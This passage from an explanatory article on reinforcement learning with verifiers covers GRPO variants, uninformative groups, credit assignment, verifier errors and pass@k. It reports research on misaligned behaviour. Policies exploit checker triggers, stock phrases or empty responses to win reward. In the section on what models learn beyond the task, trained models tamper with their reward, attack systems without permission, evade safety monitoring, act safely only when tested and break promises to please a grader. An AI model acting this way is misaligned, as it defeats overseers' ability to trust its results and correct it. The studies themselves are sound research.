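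Dr. GRPO also removes a second division, that of each response's loss by its length in tokens. Under GRPO, a wrong response of 2,000 tokens receives a quarter of the penalty per token that a wrong response of 500 tokens does, so the policy can reduce the penalty on each token by making wrong responses longer. Liu and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the growth in response length during runs such as R1-Zero's, which others had read as a sign of deeper reasoning. With both divisions removed, wrong responses stopped getting steadily longer and accuracy did not fall.

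### Groups without signal

If the verifier gives all eight responses the same reward, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. For a problem with success rate p, this happens with probability

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

If the model has probability p of answering a problem correctly, the chance that all eight responses in a group get the same mark is 0.008 at p = 0.5, so nearly every group is useful. At p = 0.05 the chance is 0.66, so the model learns nothing from about two in three groups. With R1-Zero's groups of 16, it is still 0.44.

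Real training sets contain many such problems. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight responses would give no signal. The share changes as the model learns, because the model starts to get every response in a group right on problems it has mastered.

One remedy is to filter these groups out. *DAPO* (2025), another modification of GRPO, keeps drawing problems until the batch contains only groups with mixed results. Each update therefore averages over the same number of useful problems, and training reached the same performance sooner despite the extra sampling. Khatri and colleagues left the uninformative groups out of the average without replacing them, which raised the accuracy their runs eventually approached. They gained more by permanently removing any problem once the model had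 solved it in at least 90% of attempts, since a problem that has become easy usually stays easy.

However, filtering produces no signal for hard problems. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that DAPO discards most of them after generating the responses, and so steers training towards problems of medium difficulty. It proposes sampling more responses for harder problems instead. Bay and Yearick calculated that a group needs 11 responses at p = 0.5, 36 at p = 0.1 and 69 at p = 0.05 for the expected update to reach 95% of what a very large group would give.

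Even when a group contains both right and wrong responses, its mean tends to overestimate the model's success rate on hard problems. If the model solves a problem with probability p = 0.05, any group of eight that contains a right response has a mean of at least 0.125. The right response's reward minus the mean is then at most 0.875, although its true advantage is 0.95. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error but does not remove it. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) enlarges the advantage of rare right responses on hard problems, which takes fewer than 30 lines of code on top of DAPO.

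Larger groups are not always worthwhile on hard problems. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours to test how to divide a fixed number of responses between larger groups and more updates. The best group size grew with the budget and then levelled off. On problems the starting model solved 30% to 60% of the time, groups of up to 512 responses were worthwhile at the largest budgets. On problems it solved at most one time in sixteen, groups of 512 gave a lower final accuracy than smaller ones. The extra responses mostly went to problems the model still failed, and more frequent updates on the few solvable problems helped more. This is consistent with Bay and Yearick's calculation, which concerns the quality of a single update rather than the best use of a budget.

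Developers can also choose problems by difficulty before training. Cheng, Xie and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had failed in all 128 attempts, and the model lost much of its ability to solve easier ones. Mixing in problems of moderate difficulty largely prevented the loss and only slightly lowered performance on the hard problems. Adding very easy problems did not help.

### At most one bit per response

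A verdict with two possible values contains at most one bit of information. How much it contains on average depends on how predictable it is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If the model has probability p of being right, a mark of right or wrong gives it on average 1 bit of information at p = 0.5, 0.29 at p = 0.05 and 0.08 at p = 0.01. In supervised training, the model sees the right token itself. A token it had given a probability of 0.05 supplies −log₂ 0.05 = 4.3 bits, and the next token supplies more. The essay *bits per sample* argues from this comparison that reinforcement learning is inefficient for most of the way from ignorance to competence. A model guessing at one right token among 100,000 will almost always receive a 0 that it could have predicted.

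Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* applies the argument to R1-Zero. The run produced about 5.3 million responses. If we ignore the separate reward for format, the verdicts contained at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte, for a model with 671 billion parameters.

If this accounting is right, a model should need very few adjustable parameters to learn from the verifier's marks. Thinking Machines, an AI company, tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small add-on. A run on about 10,000 problems with 32 responses each provides at most about 320,000 bits. Training the smallest add-on, with 3 million parameters, worked as well as training the whole 8-billion-parameter model.

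In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes), which shifted the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model along fixed directions. The model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all the parameters raised it to 55.2%, so training 13 numbers achieved about two-thirds of the gain from full training.

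Supervised training on GSM8K with the same 13 parameters reached 83%, compared with 91% for reinforcement learning. The paper's explanation is that a worked solution contains much that does not matter for solving the problem, such as its phrasing, and a supervised model has to store all of it, whereas a reward correlates only with the features that affect success. The comparison is imperfect because the supervised model learned from solutions it had not written, while the reinforcement learning model learned from its own responses. The starting accuracy is also unclear, since the paper gives both 76% and 88.2% for this model on GSM8K.

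These results support the claim that the verifier supplies little information, but they undermine the conclusion that the model therefore learns little. The bound limits how much information the model can gain about the ground truth, not how much its behaviour can change. A single bit can be enough to select between two methods the model can already use, and that choice may affect its answers to thousands of problems. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, adds that pre-training supplies many more bits, but most of them concern the wording of internet text, whereas every bit of the reward concerns the task. On this view, reinforcement learning works when the pre-trained model is already close to what the task requires, and fails when the model would have to learn a language from scratch.

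The 13-parameter result fits that explanation. So does the finding that Qwen models needed fewer parameters than Llama models on GSM8K, which may be because Qwen's pre-training data included similar problems. Small updates alone cannot show whether the reward can also add abilities that the model lacked.

### Which step earned the reward?

A response can run to thousands of tokens, and the verdict doesn't show which of them made the response right or wrong. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The response that reached 77 did so through two mistakes that cancelled out, and GRPO makes both mistakes more likely. If a response gets the wrong answer because of a mistake in its tenth step, GRPO also makes the nine correct steps before it less likely.

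Comparing many responses corrects much of this. In the earlier group of two right and six wrong responses, both right responses and two of the wrong ones might set up the correct equation. If the responses are equally long and the step occurs in the same context each time, its total push is 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58, or about +2.3. A sentence that restates the problem and appears in all eight responses gets a total push of zero. In real responses the contexts differ, so the cancellation is only approximate and takes many samples.

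*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) defines the true advantage of a step as the change it makes to the probability that the policy will go on to a right answer. A step that raises this probability from 0.25 to 0.60 has an advantage of 0.35. Group comparisons recover such differences on average, even though the verifier doesn't check the step itself. Counting 1 as a prime usually leads to the wrong answer, 78, so most responses that contain this mistake will push its probability down. Training doesn't correct a flawed shortcut in this way if the shortcut usually gives the right answer.

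Scoring the steps directly could reduce the noise. A process reward model is a neural network that rates each step of the reasoning, so a response that fails at the end can still earn credit for a good beginning. Even a group in which every answer is wrong can then provide a training signal. *STRIDE* (2026) gives the model written feedback on individual steps, because responses with entirely different errors all receive the same score of 0. Distillation can also provide detailed guidance, through a teacher model's token probabilities.

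*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) notes that running a second model on every step takes extra computation. The greater risk is overoptimization, as with the reward models of RLHF. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which rewording a policy's responses removed 43% of the reward it had gained, so a good part of the gain came from style. In another study they cite, when researchers used a process reward model's scores instead of checking the answer, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.11% to 31.16%. Checking only the final answer is less informative, but rewording the reasoning does not affect the result.

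### How accuracy grows with computing power

Khatri and colleagues found that the success rate under this kind of training follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of computing power:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the computing power used so far, R₀ the starting success rate and A the ceiling the run approaches. C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 1, the model has made two-thirds of the gain at twice C_mid and four-fifths at four times C_mid. The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run correctly predicted the next 50,000.

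The ceiling, A, depends on the numerical precision of the model's computations as well as on the verifier and the problems. In an early version of the method, computing the model's final layer with higher precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. The success rate in the formula is the share of responses the verifier accepts, so the curve includes any wrong answers the verifier accepts.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such forecasts hold outside the training problems. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems, generating 16 responses to each of 512 problems at every step. A second run added 5,000 programming problems. They fitted two curves to the benchmark scores from the first 200 steps: the S-shaped one and one with no ceiling, a straight line in the logarithm of computing power. Then they continued both runs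 to step 350, nearly doubling the computing power.

The straight line and the S-shaped curve each explained over 99% of the variation in the first 200 steps, on average, and were often almost indistinguishable there. Later, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted, so the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. The researchers therefore could not tell from a good early fit whether a plateau was near. The forecasts were reliable on mathematics benchmarks but much less reliable on programming and planning, even for the run trained on programming problems.

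## What happens to training when the verifier is wrong?

Training makes the responses a verifier accepts more likely and those it rejects less likely, even when the verdict is wrong. Wrong verdicts can have little effect, slow training or ruin it, depending mostly on which responses they affect. Random errors tend to cancel out over many samples, but errors that always affect responses with a certain feature do not, because the policy can learn to produce or avoid that feature.

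### Random errors

Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong response with probability ρ+ (its false-positive rate) and rejects a right response with probability ρ− (its false-negative rate). A right response then earns 1 − ρ− on average, and a wrong one earns ρ+. The difference between them is

J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−

If ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2, right responses earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones earn 0.1, so the difference, J, is 0.7. A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that decides by coin toss has J = 0. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so only this difference matters, and the errors shrink the average signal to J times what a perfect verifier would give.

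Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled what this does to GRPO when groups are large and updates are small. In the simplest version of their model, the success rate p on a problem changes at a speed proportional to

J p²(1 − p)² / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the verifier's marks. J is the only factor that can be negative, so its sign decides the direction. If J is above zero, the success rate climbs towards 1, however noisy the verifier is. If J is zero, the success rate drifts without direction. If J is below zero, wrong responses earn more than right ones, and the success rate falls towards 0. In this model, a noisy verifier with a positive J delays the result but does not change it.

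The delay is longer on problems that the model almost never or almost always solves. By the formula, the verifier with J = 0.7 trains a model at 70% of the normal speed on a problem it solves half the time, but at only 45% on a problem it solves 5% of the time and 36% on one it solves 95% of the time. The verifier accepts more wrong responses than right ones on the hard problem, and rejects more right responses than wrong ones on the easy problem. These errors make the marks vary more, which slows training because GRPO divides by that variation.

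To test the predictions, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the verdicts of the tests at random. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. After 1,410 steps, the averages over five runs were:

| J | Wrong responses accepted | Right responses rejected | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
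| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The theoretical model correctly predicts whether the success rate rises or falls, but not how fast. The success rate should change more slowly with a J of −0.1 than with a J of 0.3, yet at −0.1 the language model lost almost all of its ability in the same number of steps. Rad and colleagues suspect that response length explains part of this. A deteriorating language model may write longer responses, and the training software gave a reward of 0 to any response over the length limit, which adds false negatives and lowers J further. The runs were too short to show whether training with a noisy verifier eventually catches up.

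In the two rows with J = 0.3, false positives hurt training more than false negatives do. One reason, according to the formula, is that when most responses are wrong, false positives make the marks vary more than false negatives do, so the update is smaller. Near a success rate of 1, false negatives hurt training more.

### How much random error can training tolerate?

Some models tolerate a great deal. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025) that inverted the rewards for 40% of the training questions, which makes J equal to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. When the researchers inverted the rewards for half the questions, so that J was zero, the model learned nothing. (The prediction for J = 0 does not always hold, since some Qwen models improve on mathematics even under purely random rewards.)

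Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards on 30% of the questions. J was 0.4 in that experiment, and at that value Rad and colleagues' model predicts slower learning rather than collapse. Gupta and Joshi conclude that tolerance to incorrect rewards depends on the policy as well as on the verifier.

The damage also depends on whether an error affects a whole group or a single response. In a study by Plesner and colleagues (2026), inverting the marks of up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, but flipping 10% of individual marks lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One likely reason is that individual errors create a signal in groups that should give none. If all eight responses in a group are right and the verifier inverts every mark, the marks are still equal and every advantage is zero. But if it rejects only one, that response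 receives an advantage of −2.65, although it is as good as the others.

El Mansouri and colleagues (2026) report the largest losses from random flips, ranging from 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model. They trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, but removed the usual limit on how far one batch can move the policy. Restoring that limit recovered about 6 points in a short test, so part of the loss came from their set-up.

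Rad and colleagues show that with the penalty, training settles at a success rate where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the reference model. A smaller J weakens the pull of the reward, so training settles at a lower success rate. Many developers use such a penalty, and for them noise can cause a loss that longer training does not repair.

Verifier errors can also damage abilities outside the training task. Gupta and Joshi report that in Cai and colleagues' experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score on a separate science test fell from 73.9% to 43.9% when it was trained on uncorrected noisy rewards.

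### Errors that follow a pattern

In the J model, a verifier's chance of error depends only on whether the response is correct. This is often untrue of real verifiers, such as the checker that accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) calls such errors systematic and tests how they affect training.

They chose a task where an exact check is easy: sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with three to six terms. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps. At each step, the model wrote four responses to each of 64 new problems. The researchers then built one error at a time into the checker. The policy received the faulty marks, while the researchers recorded the correct ones as well. Afterwards, they tested each model on 500 fresh problems:

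| Error built into the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (model before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of the right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
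| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, as in earlier studies, but when the checker rejected half of OLMo's right answers, the model was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps. Systematic false negatives also delayed learning. When the checker rejected right answers that contained a certain formula marker, the models stopped using the marker and then learned arithmetic as usual.

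In an extreme version, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first almost nothing earned a reward. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo padded its responses with repeated English words, which confused the language detector. Both models then learned the arithmetic.

When the checker accepted near misses, the models soon produced them. By about step 50, the checker accepted nearly every response, so responses in the same group almost always got equal scores and training stalled. The trigger "Certainly" had a similar effect. The model began mostly correct solutions with the word, and the reward then no longer favored better ones. Much of the improvement from 20.6% to 64% or 69% may only be a sharper choice among responses the model could already give, since the untrained Qwen model solves 53.3% of the problems when it samples words less randomly.

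Training collapsed when "python" was the trigger. The models learned to write something that looked like a Python program, followed by an invented output, instead of just adding the word to a normal solution. They could not run the program, so the output was an arbitrary number, but the checker accepted it.

This collapse contradicts the J model, which predicts that accuracy should have risen or stayed level. The checker never rejected a right answer, so ρ− was zero and J could not fall below zero at any point in training. The model fails because it assumes that all wrong responses are equally likely to be accepted, whereas this checker always gave 1 to wrong responses with the word and 0 to those without it. Producing the word was easier than learning to add decimals, and the style of response that came with the word replaced the arithmetic.

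### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between "Certainly" and "python" with a measure they call conditional advantage. They compute each response's true advantage from the correct marks, then average over the responses that contain the trigger. In the earlier group of two right and six wrong responses, a phrase that occurs in both right responses and two of the wrong ones has a conditional advantage of (2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58) / 4, or about +0.58. A phrase that occurs only in wrong responses has a conditional advantage of −0.58.

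They tested the idea on OLMo with 51 three-word phrases, each of which served as the trigger in one training run. Each phrase occurred in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
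| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases that usually accompany right answers led to a plateau, whether they were common or rare. Phrases that usually accompany wrong answers caused a collapse if they were common. With "reason step by", which comes from the instructions, the model ended up repeating the instructions and gave no answer. Rare phrases that usually accompany wrong answers did no harm, because the model learned to solve the problems correctly and the phrases became even rarer. Each phrase was tested in only one run, so single results could be luck, but the pattern held across the set.

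How reliably the error occurs also matters. When the checker accepted "python" responses only 80% of the time, training was slow but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the error, and training was almost normal. At that rate, a wrong answer with the trigger receives an average reward of 0.5 and a right answer receives 1, so the policy gains more reward by learning arithmetic. An intermittent error is therefore much less dangerous than a perfectly reproducible one, even though reproducibility is part of what makes a rule-based reward seem objective.

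The checker's error rate at the start of training does not predict the outcome. One checker's errors involved responses containing "python", which the untrained models rarely produced, so it initially looked almost perfect. In another test, the checker accepted near misses only above or only below the right answer. This allowed fewer errors than accepting them on both sides, but the models ended up worse, perhaps because they learned to overestimate or underestimate.

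The outcome also depends on the model being trained. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python", so the error involving that word had no effect on it. Accepting near misses had only stalled the other models, but it made this model's accuracy collapse unless the tolerance was tiny. The main results held in repeated runs, with two other training algorithms, and on a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. However, the errors were artificial and arithmetic is a narrow task, so the study shows that these effects can happen but doesn't measure how often they do.

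### Leaky tests

Zhang tested the effect of naturally occurring verifier errors by training two copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model whose false positives were described earlier. Both copies trained on the same 250 MBPP programming tasks. The original tests determined the first copy's rewards, and the much larger set of extra tests determined the second's. Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds of 400 steps each and specified the main analysis in advance.

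The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward, but the model trained on them was only 0.20 points worse on held-out problems, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse. The weak tests inflated the training score but had little or no effect on what the model learned.

The result offers only limited reassurance, because training raised both models' held-out accuracy by only about 2 points. A loss of 0.74 points would be over a third of that gain. The experiment rules out a large harm at this scale but provides little evidence about longer training or larger models.

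The policy did not learn to exploit the weak tests as Egashira and colleagues' models exploited "python", and Zhang found no simple trigger it could have learned. On the task that produced the most false positives, the 55 programs confirmed as wrong were all different. The tests failed to correct the kinds of mistake the untrained model already made, but they did not teach it new ones. The share of false positives among the rewarded programs stayed at around 15% throughout training, and in two other small models it did not grow over 800 steps either.

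Wrong answer keys can do more damage. In experiments summarized by Gupta and Joshi, Zhu and Kang used the model's own wrong answers as the incorrect keys. The average loss over five mathematics benchmarks grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were. A model can also exploit a fixed rule. On the logic benchmark where a response can pass by listing the examples, the verifier's score and the true score began to diverge at about step 250, and the true score stopped improving.

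### Fallible judges

The worst recorded natural failures involve language models as verifiers. Gupta and Joshi describe a run by Zhao and colleagues in which the policy learned that the judge accepted a stock opening phrase with no solution after it. By the end, 94% of its responses consisted of that phrase. Li, Wu and Liu (2025) trained a policy against a judge that answered yes or no, and 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed. Most of the collapsed policies wrote empty responses, and this behavior became fixed within about 170 steps.

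These failures match the pattern in the arithmetic study. An empty response or a stock phrase is easy to produce, the judge reliably accepts it, and it leaves no room for a right answer. Half of Li, Wu and Liu's runs did not fail, which suggests that chance plays a part. The policy has to produce the trigger by chance before it can learn to use it.

More accurate judges help, but accuracy only roughly predicts how well a judge will work in training. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than it was before training, and judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Those accuracies were measured on a fixed set of responses, and a judge can become less reliable as the responses change. In a study of judges without reference answers, the share of wrong responses they rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the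 responses grew stronger. That study did not involve training, so it is still unclear how far a judge's accuracy falls during a training run.

### Remedies and their limits

**Correcting the update.** If the verifier's error rates are known, the training program can compensate by subtracting ρ+ from the reward and dividing by J. The corrected reward averages 1 for right responses and 0 for wrong ones. If ρ+ is 0.1 and the other error rate is 0.2, an accepted response gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. GRPO's normalization would cancel this rescaling, so the program has to apply the correction after normalizing. Dividing by J also magnifies the noise when J is small.

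A variant by Cai and colleagues needs only the false-negative rate, which they estimated during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small language model. Gupta and Joshi report that when artificial errors depended on the answer's format, the corrected run scored 31.2 and the uncorrected run 20.4. With a real rule-based checker, such corrections gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points. The corrections failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. Nobody has tested them on errors that the policy can exploit.

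**Rechecking rejected answers.** Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recheck answers that a rule-based checker rejects. Adding it to training raised the policy's final accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each step by only 6%. They did not report how often the small model accepts wrong answers, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

Huang and colleagues' hybrid verifier, which combines rules with a model, gained 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time. When they fine-tuned the model to verify better, the policy learned to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepted, and the reward diverged from true accuracy at about step 450. A discriminative verifier, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, did not fail in this way. A verifier that scores better on a fixed test may also bring little benefit in training. xVerify, a model that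 classifies answers far more accurately than Math-Verify, improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

Li, Wu and Liu fine-tuned their judge on the meaningless responses it had wrongly accepted. The average number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses they had seen earlier across two datasets recurred. But a new search found other meaningless responses, which the fine-tuned judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. A policy trained for longer might find these too.

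**Repairing tests and answer keys.** Developers can look for weak tests before training. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed a set of extra tests. This count predicted well which tasks would later give undeserved rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the 18 worst test suites out of 250 would remove about half of the false positives, although some of those 18 rank high because the extra tests are faulty.

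An automated procedure in Rajan's study repaired 9 of 11 vulnerable programming tasks for $3.60. Such repairs make the training score more accurate, but Zhang's comparison suggests they may not improve a small model much. Rechecking the answers was the only remedy that worked for wrong answer keys.

**Occasional use of a trusted verifier.** Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with the exact one at regular intervals. When they used the exact checker at one step in ten, most runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. For the "python" error, this only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took the exact checker at every second step.

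The policy usually kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker therefore accepted everything and gave no signal, and all the learning came from the steps with the exact checker. Using the exact checker on only some steps could suit a developer whose accurate verifier takes too many resources to run all the time, but it does not help where no accurate verifier exists.

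**Penalizing signs of cheating.** Wu and Tang (2026) studied a setting where the model could alter its own evaluation. They found a pattern in the model's activations that accompanied cheating, and lowered the advantage of responses that showed it. One small model's cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9% of attempts, and its success rate on programming problems rose from 1.2% to 12.0%.

According to Gupta and Joshi, no remedy has been shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors at once. Only seven of the studies they surveyed tested a defence against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models.

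### What models learn beyond the task

Some side effects are harder to notice than a collapse into empty responses, which is obvious to anyone who reads them. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes experiments in four artificial environments where models learned shortcuts, such as overstating how sure they were of an answer or behaving safely only when a situation looked like a test. In some cases, the usual performance score stayed the same or rose while the shortcut became more common. Some shortcuts also spread through further training or became harder to remove.

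Cheating can also pass from one model to another. Khalifa and colleagues (2026), whom Gupta and Joshi summarize, fine-tuned six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Two of eight models trained without such examples also learned to cheat.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in 2025 that training a model on open cheating increased its misconduct in situations unrelated to its training tasks. In a larger experiment, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 environments from Anthropic's real training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. They regard the result as a plausible picture of what a real training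 run might produce if the company had made no serious effort to prevent and detect cheating.

The model learned to cheat, and its misbehavior in simulated tests was then much worse than anything the training tasks had called for. It attacked computer systems without permission to get answers, tampered with its own reward, and tried to evade safety monitoring. Its written reasoning strongly emphasized satisfying the grader or getting a high score. Before this training, the same model never carried out an unauthorized attack.

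In tests with no obvious grader and no reward for misbehaving, Qi and colleagues found no sign that the model tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or pursue rewards beyond the task at hand. They add that ordinary behavioral tests would hardly have revealed the problem. They tentatively conclude that cheating during training may have contributed to real incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems. Comparing the model with the starting model cannot settle this, because the two differ in the amount of reinforcement learning as well as in the cheating.

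The model's dependence on a visible grader suggests that it had learned to pursue a favourable verdict for its own sake. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model seeking reward and a model trying to do the task properly act identically whenever the grader rewards proper behaviour, so an accurate verifier cannot distinguish them.

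Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety research group Apollo Research therefore changed what the model believed. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while company leaders prefer honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. If the copies' behavior then differs in line with what each believes the grader rewards, the model is seeking reward. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognize the test.

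One study tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run meant to improve capabilities, without safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The late version broke it 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 programming tests on harmless matters of style, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on. Their preference between other parties, such as users and company leaders, changed little.

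The trend was stronger in some tests than in others, and all the o3 versions come from a single training run, so other models may develop differently. Fine-tuning on either set of documents also made the early version more honest, probably because both sets mention honesty so often. The comparison between the two copies accounts for this, since both were trained on documents that mention honesty. When researchers deliberately trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests, its average shift towards the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

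*Physics of RL*, an essay that analyses a simple mathematical model, suggests that variety in the training tasks is one reason reward-seeking could grow even if the verifier makes few mistakes. Working out what the grader rewards helps in every task, so every task can reinforce it, while a habit that works in only one kind of task gains strength only from that kind. In the mathematical model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided the tasks are varied enough. A reader's comment on the essay points out that this requires learning in one environment to carry over to the others.

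Repairing the verifier may not stop a model from seeking reward. The usual way to correct a model that has learned the wrong goal is to add training tasks where the right and wrong goals lead to different answers. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model can pass these tasks too. If it correctly predicts what the repaired verifier will accept, it earns the full reward, so the update doesn't correct its goal.

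## Does rewarding right answers teach new reasoning?

When training with a verifier raises a model's accuracy, the model may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may only have become more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. Higher accuracy also doesn't show that the reasoning behind the right answers is sound, because most verifiers check only the answer.

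### One attempt or many

Researchers usually measure what a model can solve with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If the model gets a problem right with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that is right 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 0.05 and a pass@64 of about 0.96. If training raises that rate to 50%, pass@1 grows tenfold, but pass@64 can gain at most 0.04.

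A benchmark score averages over problems, so the two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves eight of them half the time and never solves the other two. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 40%, while its pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 80%.

To estimate pass@k, researchers draw n responses, count the c correct ones, and work out what share of all possible selections of k responses would include a correct one:

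pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If one of four responses is right, the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5.

Whether a model "can" solve a problem depends on how many attempts it gets. A language model gives every finite text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would solve every problem. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, it has only a 2.5% chance of solving it within 256 attempts.

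### The case that training concentrates existing ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. Both models in each pair received the same prompts, without worked examples, and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

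Yue and colleagues also followed one model through training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
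| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the drop in pass@256 on the test problems came after step 150, when pass@1 on those problems had almost stopped rising. Pass@256 may not drop early in training. With another algorithm, Reinforce++, pass@256 on the test problems was 69.7%, slightly above the starting model's.

The trained models mostly solved problems that the starting models could also solve. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the starting model was to produce the trained model's responses, and found that they resembled the responses the starting model was already most likely to write. They concluded that RLVR adds no new reasoning paths. The probability test covered only two problems, so it is weak support for such a general claim.

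Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, gave models far more attempts, up to 8,192 per problem in mathematics and 16,384 on some puzzles. They compared each trained model with its starting model question by question and counted how many questions both solved, only one solved, or neither solved:

| Trained model | Both solved | Gained by training | Lost by training | Neither solved |
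|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
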